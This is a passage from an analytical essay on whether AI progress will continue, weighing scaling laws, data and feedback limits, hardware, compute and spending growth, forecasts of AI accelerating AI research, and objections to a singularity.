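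In the first row, the general method's error is still about 38% after 14 doublings, halfway to the crossing. A sensible researcher would choose the specialised method at that point, which helps explain why so many researchers in Sutton's cases backed methods that later lost. But they would have no good way to know whether the irreducible error was zero or 15%. Videau and colleagues tested their formula over a tenfold increase in compute, and forecasting the crossing requires applying it over a 170-million-fold increase.

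The example also assumes that the specialised method has stopped improving, but it may keep improving if its built-in assumption is exactly true. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms. Rotating a molecule leaves its energy unchanged and rotates the forces with it. One network had to learn this from examples, while three others had this kind of symmetry built in to different degrees. The exponent for compute was 0.142 for the network with no built-in symmetry and 0.403 for the network with the most elaborate form of it, so ten times the compute cut their errors by 28% and 60% respectively. The specialised network's lead therefore grew with compute, contrary to the bitter lesson.

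Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used models small enough to train on a single graphics chip and studied only one kind of task. They also cite a contrary result from *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), in which networks without built-in symmetry performed as well as those with it, given enough compute and extra training examples made by rotating the originals. Still, their experiment shows that the explanation for the bitter lesson covers only human knowledge that is approximately rather than exactly right, like most rules about chess positions or edges in photographs.

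### Enough data

More compute helps only if there is enough data to use it on. In Videau and colleagues' formula, as a model grows without limit on a fixed amount of data D, the error approaches but never falls below (B/D^β)^k + E. Repeating the data helps for a while. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1% of their molecules for 100 passes, the general network followed its power law at first, then departed from it because it had begun to memorise the examples. Adding rotated copies of the molecules restored the power law, but someone has to know about the symmetry to do this.

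Better data has been a large part of recent progress. For Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, researchers paired model designs with public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained small language models on each pairing. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed by as much as a factor of 12, while the same switch in model design cut it by as much as a factor of 3.7. Most of the datasets were selected from the same web archive, and the gains from selecting more carefully from a fixed archive are limited. The researchers add that careful selection may matter less for large models, and that new designs helped mainly by making larger training runs workable.

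*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes between having too little data, having poor data, and having data with gaps in what it covers. Gaps may be the hardest to fix with compute. For instance, there is plenty of computer code to learn from, but little record of how good researchers decide what to try next. Forethought still expects data to slow AI progress but not stop it. The learning algorithm that mastered chess also mastered Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. AI systems very good at AI research could therefore design an algorithm that learns from as few examples as people need, then apply it to other kinds of work.

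People show that such efficient learning is possible. But this reply assumes that AI first becomes very good at AI research using today's algorithms, which need far more data than people do. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could plausibly delay that stage.

### Fast and cheap feedback

A system that learns by trial and error has to find out whether its attempts worked. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, call the time this takes the feedback information loop (FIL), and argue that long loops put a fundamental limit on purely data-driven methods. AlphaGo Zero learned from about 4.9 million games, and a computer can tell who has won a finished game in under a second. Testing a chemical synthesis can take anything from an hour to several weeks. Rozanov and colleagues treat a million checks as a low estimate of what successful systems have needed, and a thousand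 as an optimistic one. Done one after another, the checks would take this long:

| Time for one check | A thousand checks | A million checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes | 12 days |
| 1 minute | 17 hours | 694 days |
| 1 hour | 42 days | 114 years |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 2,738 years |
| 1 week | 19 years | 19,165 years |

Rozanov and colleagues then tested whether expert knowledge helps when feedback is slow. The task was to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, for 100 problems from the KernelBench benchmark. Compiling and testing one kernel takes minutes. In the baseline, a language model revised its program after seeing the test results. Their method also gave the model instructions for the stage at which the program had failed. The stages followed the order a human programmer would use: get the program to compile, run, give the right answer, and then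 run faster.

The share of correct programs rose from 21% to 33% for gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model, and from 9% to 20% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Speed improved much less. Even with the new instructions, no model produced kernels twice as fast as the standard code on more than 5% of the problems. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the share of correct programs fell from 5% to 2%.

This is weak evidence for the hypothesis. Feedback took minutes on every problem, so the experiment can't show that expert knowledge becomes more valuable as feedback takes longer. The added instructions were also closer to general debugging advice than to expertise in graphics chips. One comparison even supports Sutton's view, because training on more data helped more than the instructions did. The instructions raised Qwen3-30B-A3B from 2% to 12% correct, but a version of that model with extra training on code scored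 22% without them and 23% with them. Rozanov and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that built-in knowledge matters most when data is scarce.

The waiting times in the table don't depend on the experiment, but they assume that checks run one at a time. Rozanov and colleagues give the number of checks as M = kB/τ, where k is the number running in parallel, B is the time available and τ is the length of each check. With a thousand running at once, a million one-hour checks take 42 days instead of 114 years. AlphaGo Zero also depended on running games in parallel, playing about 19 a second during its three days of training. Running checks in parallel doesn't save money, however. At $100 each, a million checks cost $100 million at any speed. Some learning also has to happen in sequence, because the results of one round determine what is worth trying in the next.

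Another reply is to simulate the slow process. Rozanov and colleagues answer that a simulator needs real data, and that systems trained in simulation often fail in the real world. These problems are serious for simulators that learn from observation, but less so where scientists already know the underlying laws. The networks in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's study learned from quantum physics calculations for 34 million molecules instead of laboratory measurements, so their predictions can only be as good as those calculations.

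Developers can also get more from each check, because a model can train on the same worked solution repeatedly without anyone verifying it again. Rozanov and colleagues mention a language model that reached leading results in competition mathematics after training on only 817 examples. They object that it went through the examples 15 times, making over 12,000 training steps, and they count each step as if it needed a new check. The number of checks needed is closer to 817. If each took a day, doing them one after another would take a little over two years. The stronger objection is that this model had already learned from an enormous amount of text.

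That earlier learning matters because it raises the chance that each attempt succeeds. If that chance is p, the chance of at least one success in M attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^M. With p = 0.1% and M = 100, it is under 10%, and raising p to 1% lifts it to 63%. Rozanov and colleagues would raise p with expert knowledge, but their results with the coding models suggest that training on related data can raise it too. Slow feedback is therefore a real obstacle where experiments are slow and expensive and little related data exists, but the size of the obstacle will vary greatly between fields.

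### A measurable goal

Feedback also has to measure what developers want. In Go, the rules determine who has won. An older essay from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology argued that self-play works for Go because the game is a self-contained world, and that fields where it brings large improvements would be the exception. Reinforcement learning has since helped language models reach gold-medal standard in programming contests, so the exceptions extend beyond games. But a computer can check the answers in programming contests, as it can in Go, and AI's results are still weaker on tasks that require judgement. If developers can score only a stand-in for their goal, such as whether a reader likes an answer, extra compute may raise the score without improving the work.

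Predicting text avoids part of this difficulty, because every document contains its own correct answers. That is one reason language models learn something about almost every subject. But predicting text well is a different goal from doing a job well. *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) summarises computer scientist Sara Hooker's argument that scaling laws reliably predict only how well a model predicts text, not how well it will perform particular tasks. So even with a perfectly accurate scaling law, we wouldn't know how much compute advanced AI needs.

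### Suitable hardware

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep learning. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks and backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter, but most of the field did not accept deep networks until decades later. Ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications that these networks need. Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, were good at them, and researchers began using them for this in the 2000s. In 2012, Google needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

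Whether a method "improves with compute" depends partly on which kind of compute is cheap. Hooker gives capsule networks, designed to fix some weaknesses of convolution, as an example of a method that may have lost out for this reason. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for matrix multiplication. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and takes two to three years, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers.

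This history only partly supports the inevitability argument. Bad luck with hardware delayed deep learning by decades but didn't prevent it, as we would expect if it was going to succeed eventually and only the timing depended on chance. But we know about deep learning because suitable chips eventually appeared. If other ideas still lack suitable hardware, the methods that have succeeded so far may not be the ones with the most potential.

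Hooker also doubted in 2020 that developers could keep making networks larger. She noted that nearly doubling the parameters of one vision network, from 21.8 to 41.1 million, had raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 80%. She compared pursuing human-like intelligence this way to building a ladder to the moon. Language models have since improved with scale far more than that example suggests. In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she writes that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B and BLOOM 176B, which have more than twenty times as many parameters.

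But training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the model's size. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and BLOOM on about 366 billion, so training the smaller model took nearly twice as much compute as training BLOOM, although only about a fifth as much as training Falcon. Hooker's comparison is good evidence that newer models use their parameters better, and the Falcon case suggests that they use compute better too. But the comparison doesn't rule out that a larger model built and trained in the new way would do better still.

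### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that more efficient methods would sustain progress if compute stopped growing. They began with an earlier estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance in language models by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To trace the source of this gain, they defined f(C) as the factor by which a new method reduces the compute needed to match an old method run with compute C. If f is constant, everyone benefits equally, but if it rises with C, those with the most compute benefit most.

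They first tested individual improvements on small models by removing them one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference. Together, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, well below the 21.7-fold product of their separate effects. They then compared two network designs at several sizes. The older one, the LSTM, reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, while the transformer, which replaced it, can relate any two tokens directly. The transformer's error fell faster as compute grew, so its advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extending the curves to the compute of leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

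At that scale, dividing compute better between model size and data multiplied the gain by another 3.7, and all the other changes together multiplied it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes whose benefit depended on the amount of compute account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. For a very small model, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. Researchers have spent far less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap. But when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, likewise concludes in *The least understood driver of AI progress*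 that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from a few changes that work best at large scale.

These findings link premises 2 and 3 of the inevitability argument more closely. If compute stopped growing, methods would probably improve more slowly, partly because researchers could not discover which changes help only at scale. Trends in efficiency can also mislead. The efficiency of successive transformers appears to grow by about 63% a year when they are compared with an LSTM, simply because each is larger than the last, but it does not grow at all when they are compared with a slightly simpler transformer. A forecaster who adds the 63% trend to the growth of compute may be counting some of the same progress twice.

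*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme case in which capability equals min(Q, C)·C, where Q is the quality of the available algorithms and C is training compute. Once Q exceeds C, better algorithms add no capability until compute catches up. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. If compute stopped growing, they might look for improvements that work at a fixed scale. Gundlach and colleagues' data can't settle this, since compute grew throughout the period they studied. Forethought suggests that algorithmic progress might be about half as fast if training compute stayed constant.

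### Whether intelligence is impossible to model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that no amount of compute will produce artificial general intelligence. They say human intelligence comes from a complex system that keeps evolving, depends on its context and has no fixed set of possible states. They conclude that no program can reproduce what such a system does, because computers can only run mathematical models and mathematics can model such systems only in part.

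The formal part of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a single player who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning normally assumes that the cases a system handles in use follow the same distribution as those in its training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this assumption always fails because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic.

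If they are right about that, good results in training do not guarantee good results later, but success is still possible. Their gamble is itself non-ergodic, yet one line of arithmetic describes it completely. They reply that real complex systems are not so simple. In that case, non-ergodicity alone cannot put intelligence beyond mathematics.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer three objections. One cites a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. They correctly reply that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right network, and that it assumes the function is fixed. Another objection is that the brain is a physical system, and that a computer can in principle simulate any such system. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the initial state of about 10²⁶ particles, which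 nobody can measure.

Landgrebe and Smith are probably right that nobody will copy a brain in this way, but advanced AI doesn't require it. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without a model of his brain. Landgrebe and Smith hold that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system, since intoxication or illness in one part of the brain can impair thought. That is evidence about how brains work, but other systems may produce intelligent behaviour differently. They also accept that the brain is physical and copes with new situations. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model, so the lack of one cannot by itself show that training will fail.

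The remaining objection is that AI systems keep getting higher scores on tests. Landgrebe and Smith cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed on a popular programming test. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the answers from memory. But Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that bad tests do not prove their thesis, and that models are still improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent memorisation.

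Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail tests whose material is constantly renewed, because they cannot cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token sequences, so language models deal with new ones all the time. If the prediction is about new kinds of problem, the programming olympiad is a partial test, because its organisers set new problems every year. Ficek and colleagues reported that an AI system outscored the best human contestant in 2026. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that new olympiad problems resemble old ones. To make their prediction testable, they would need to specify in advance a kind of novelty that people can handle and machines cannot.

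## Whether computing power and research effort will keep growing

Sutton expected computation to become plentiful because it keeps getting cheaper, but cheaper chips explain little of the recent growth in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At 30% a year, chips would take more than five years to become four times as cost-effective.

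A developer's compute is the product of three quantities: how much computing a dollar buys, how many dollars the world spends on AI hardware, and what share of that hardware the developer gets. The compute used to train a single model also depends on how long the training run lasts. Each of these four factors has its own limits.

Most public figures on AI computing power come from Epoch AI. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimate the world's supply of AI chips. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* compares Anthropic with OpenAI. The usual unit is the H100 equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

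| Quantity | Latest figure | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity of all AI chips | about 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 3.3-fold since 2022 | Emberson; Epoch AI |
| Capacity of chips sold each quarter | – | 2.5-fold since 2024 | You |
| Compute for training the largest language models | little data on closed models since early 2025 | 4- to 5-fold | Epoch AI |
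| Anthropic's spending on compute | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | 4-fold | You |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | $50 billion planned for 2026 | 3-fold | Epoch AI; You |
| Power capacity of OpenAI's data centres | 1.9 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025 | 3-fold | Epoch AI |

The first two rows point to a modest slowdown. If the capacity sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total must eventually slow from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year.

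### What can keep growing

Much of the growth in computing power has come from higher spending, which can't keep rising at this rate for long. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and that it took up most of those companies' operating profits. If it grew by 70% a year, it would equal today's entire world output in about nine years. Investors would presumably become unwilling to fund that growth long before then, unless AI had made the economy grow much faster.

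Developers have also increased their compute by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers and to other uses, such as choosing which advertisements people see. If two companies with a combined 20% share quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years, and after that they can grow only as fast as the supply.

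If chips improve by 30% a year, the world would at that point have to roughly triple its spending every year to keep quadrupling compute (4/1.3 ≈ 3.1). Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that the growth of compute is not sustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

Longer training runs offer only a one-off gain. Suppose a developer wants a model by a certain date and must fix its chips and methods when training starts. If available compute and algorithm quality together grow at a continuous rate g, a run of length d delivers effective compute proportional to d·e^(−gd), which is greatest when d = 1/g. With compute growing fourfold a year and algorithms improving threefold, g = ln 12 and the best length is about five months. If combined growth fell from twelvefold to twofold a year, the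 best length would be about 17 months. The calculation is rough because developers can add chips during a run, but tripling a run's length increases effective compute by less than one year of growth at the recent pace.

Falling computing prices can continue to add computing power for longer than the other sources of growth, but they do so slowly, and prices sometimes rise. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 because demand grew faster than supply. Better design can increase capacity for particular uses. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for inference (running trained models) for AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

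Inference also competes with research for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to supply it 3.4-fold, though the demand figure relies on rough proxies. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as weekly users of its coding assistant rose to four million. Serving paying customers therefore takes compute away from research, but it also brings in money to buy more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

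If spending stopped growing, compute would keep growing for some time, because each year's chips add to those already running. Suppose the world has 20 million H100 equivalents, having tripled its stock in the past year, and that spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 30% a year. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock would grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, and its growth would gradually fall towards 30%. A spending ceiling would therefore probably slow growth markedly over several years rather than stop it suddenly.

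### Power, land and data

Data centres need land and electricity, and local opposition in the United States now threatens access to both. 虎嗅网's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, reports that at least 21 large data-centre projects were cancelled between July and early November 2026, compared with 23 in all of 2025. Several states have paused approvals or have new governors who promise to do so. Anthropic listed such pauses as a risk in the prospectus it filed in October.

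The article considers an extreme case in which all data centre projects not yet under construction are frozen. American data centres of all kinds now use about 60 GW. Projects already under construction would raise the total to between 120 and 150 GW around 2028, where it would stay. OpenAI alone expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Under the freeze, effective compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) would grow about sixfold a year instead of 12- to 15-fold. The sixfold growth would come from chips doing twice as much per watt and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year.

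Sixfold is probably too high for such a freeze. With power fixed, companies would gain from more efficient chips only as fast as they replaced old ones, and algorithms probably would not keep improving threefold a year with less compute for experiments. But the scenario leaves out data centres abroad, which companies would surely try to build. A complete freeze is also much more severe than anything states have adopted.

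Epoch AI projected in 2024 that developers would be training language models on roughly the entire stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Reaching that point would not end progress, since developers already rely heavily on training models through trial and error and on material written by models. But these methods require compute, whereas the supply of web text grew with little effort from developers.

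### A model of a compute slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how long a slowdown in compute growth would delay AI progress. It measures an AI system's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the system completes 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

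Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms A:

Y = F(A·C).

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments that use compute X:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·X^λ, with β and λ above zero.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ/A^β. The next percentage gain therefore gets harder to find as algorithms improve, but easier with more experiments. The growth rate stabilizes when these two effects balance, which happens when A's growth rate is λ/β times X's. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that reaching this balance takes only months when compute is growing quickly.

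If training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at the rate

ε·(1 + λ/β)·g,

where ε is the percentage rise in the time horizon for each 1% rise in training compute. The time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, so ε must have been steady too. If it remains so, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, and its doubling time goes from seven months to fourteen. Compute counts twice in this model, once for training and once for discovering better algorithms, so nothing is left to make up for its loss.

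The same reasoning lowers the estimate for a freeze on American data centres. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its continuous growth rate halves. The rate for algorithms then halves too, so their yearly improvement falls from threefold to √3, or about 1.7-fold. Effective compute therefore grows about 3.5-fold a year rather than sixfold.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that the first AI system to complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, instead of 2029 as the past trend implies. A system that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend implies. The delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because more of the progress they need falls after 2028.

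The assumption that ε stays constant has been tested only on a small scale. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms. After the team adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute, a single value of ε accounted for 95% of the variation across 30 data points. But the largest models showed signs of levelling off. When the team allowed for this, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven.

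The model of Whitfill and colleagues also treats all improvements in methods as increases in the same variable, A, an assumption that is already doubtful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress has sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of AI ability, including the time horizon. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, and for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then progress two to three times as fast, a change that the model of Whitfill and colleagues cannot represent.

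The most important assumption is that experiments, rather than people, limit research. Whitfill and colleagues relax it in an appendix by adding research labour to their model. Using earlier estimates for OpenAI, whose staff has grown about 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Human researchers can't replace much compute because companies can't hire them fast enough, but AI researchers might be able to.

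### AI doing AI research

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has done the most detailed outside study of whether this has begun. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

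The published evidence is mainly an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4, which may mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models or that other companies tune theirs more closely to the tests.

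METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

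Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed material included the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most directly on whether the acceleration can last. But METR took no payment and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its report deserves a good deal more weight than a company's own announcement, though less than a study whose data anyone could reanalyse.

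Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall pace of AI progress implies a much larger increase in the work researchers do. Training compute contributes part of that progress, so if it is still growing at the same rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be doing four to nine times as much work. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, which the company says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

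Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration to credit to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and this compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out. In the formula he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. After allowing for the extra experiments, he puts AI's share below half. This is plausible, since You's figures show that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. AI may have caused the purchases too, by making the experiments worth running, but an acceleration that needs ever more experimental compute would still weaken when the compute ran short.

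### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development even if compute stays fixed, which they call a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues' extended model gives a condition for this. Let w be the share of labour, as opposed to compute, in research, and suppose that AI does all the research, that its effective labour grows in proportion to A, and that experimental compute is fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

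A^(wλ − β).

Progress accelerates if w·λ/β is above 1 and slows if it is below. The estimates for OpenAI are w ≈ 0.67 and λ/β ≈ 0.95, which multiply to about 0.64. Each round of improvement would therefore bring a smaller percentage gain than the one before. For progress to accelerate, labour would have to grow faster than about the 1.6th power of A.

A modest improvement might turn a system that needs constant supervision into one that works alone, multiplying the useful work it does. The estimates also come from a time when AI did little of the research. Even so, they show that AI can speed up research a great deal without starting a self-reinforcing process.

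The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development. It revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI now makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, a speedup reached five months earlier than in the scenario. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" is likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They roughly mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers and no AI. Their most bullish member had previously given such AI only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

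Several methods produced similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending what its staff say about their productivity gives mid-2028. The group also ran its existing model, and the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate had a median date of February 2027.

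The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them use evidence from one company over about one year. The filtered model is also questionable because, less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had given a probability below 4% to an acceleration this large by November 2026. Keeping only the rare futures that matched METR's estimate favours those in which AI progress strongly speeds up further AI research. But an observation this unlikely could also mean that the model is wrong in a way that would change its later predictions. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no firm conclusion.

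### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind can last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the view that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would take a long period of accelerating growth, and he thinks such an unusual claim needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. Extrapolating from past growth can be misleading. A 1960 model fitted past population growth well but predicted that the world's population, now a little over 8 billion, would become infinite in 2026.

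Part of Thorstad's case is that good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip companies had to increase research spending so much to sustain Moore's law that their research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

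Bottlenecks and physical limits also constrain growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power all take time. The smallest transistors are only about ten atoms across, which limits how much further they can shrink.

Finally, Thorstad points out that exponential growth in computing has brought at best linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and several other tasks. He challenges defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has grown exponentially. The time horizon is a partial answer, since it has doubled repeatedly. But Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute lengthens the time horizon less than threefold. Its growth looks exponential only because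 compute has grown even faster, which supports Thorstad's point about how much computing each gain requires.

METR's findings matter more, because the idea that AI would speed up AI research was largely speculation when Thorstad wrote, and there is now reasonable evidence that it has done so at one leading company. His point that ideas get harder to find does not rule this out, since a company can offset falling research productivity by doing much more research, as the chip industry did for decades. If Cotra is right that a tenfold gain in labour only doubles progress, bottlenecks and harder-to-find ideas are already absorbing most of the gain, as Thorstad would expect.

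METR's findings cannot show that the acceleration will last. Thorstad criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for inferring sustained growth from a single moment in the history of computing, Alan Turing's early work. Thorstad argues that the growth rate at one point on a curve does not give the shape of the rest. One year at Anthropic is far better evidence than an anecdote about Turing, but it is still a short period, and spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at the time.

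Thorstad's objection weakens forecasts of advanced AI much less than it weakens the case for a singularity. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he concedes that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. The AI Futures Project's simplest forecast requires no further acceleration, only another year of progress at the recent pace. One can therefore agree with Thorstad about the singularity and still expect advanced AI soon.

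### When the inputs change

Whitfill and colleagues' extended model can show how far a change of inputs would move the trend. With their estimates, the continuous yearly growth rate of the time horizon is

0.454 × (1.31 × growth rate of compute + 0.64 × growth rate of research labour).

According to the table, OpenAI's staff has recently grown 1.6-fold a year, but labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year to make up for halving the growth rate of compute.

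| Yearly growth of compute | Doubling time if labour grows 1.6-fold | Doubling time if labour grows 6.7-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.6 months | 6.0 months |
| 2-fold | 15 months | 8.6 months |
| 1.3-fold (better chips only) | 28 months | 12 months |

The top left figure is somewhat longer than the seven months observed between 2019 and 2025, so the differences between the cells mean more than their exact values. The cells range from well above the old pace to less than a third of it, and we can't tell from the old trend which one we will be in. That trend came from rapidly growing compute and slowly growing teams of people. Extending it may overestimate progress if spending reaches its limit, or underestimate it if AI takes over the research.

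The formula also leaves out a connection between the two changes. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers run on chips, so a shortage of compute would limit the supply of labour as well as the experiments. More efficient models would ease the shortage, because the same chips could then run more AI researchers. Whether they would ease it enough depends on how quickly AI can improve its own algorithms with a fixed supply of chips, and no developer has had to try that yet.

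## How technology trends are extrapolated and how often the forecasts hold

Most forecasts of AI progress assume that a past rate of improvement will continue. The philosopher Karl Popper gave the classic reasons for distrusting such forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which attacks the idea that history follows laws we can use to predict its course. He mainly had Marxism in mind, but he thought people also mistook technical progress for a law.

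### Laws, trends and future knowledge

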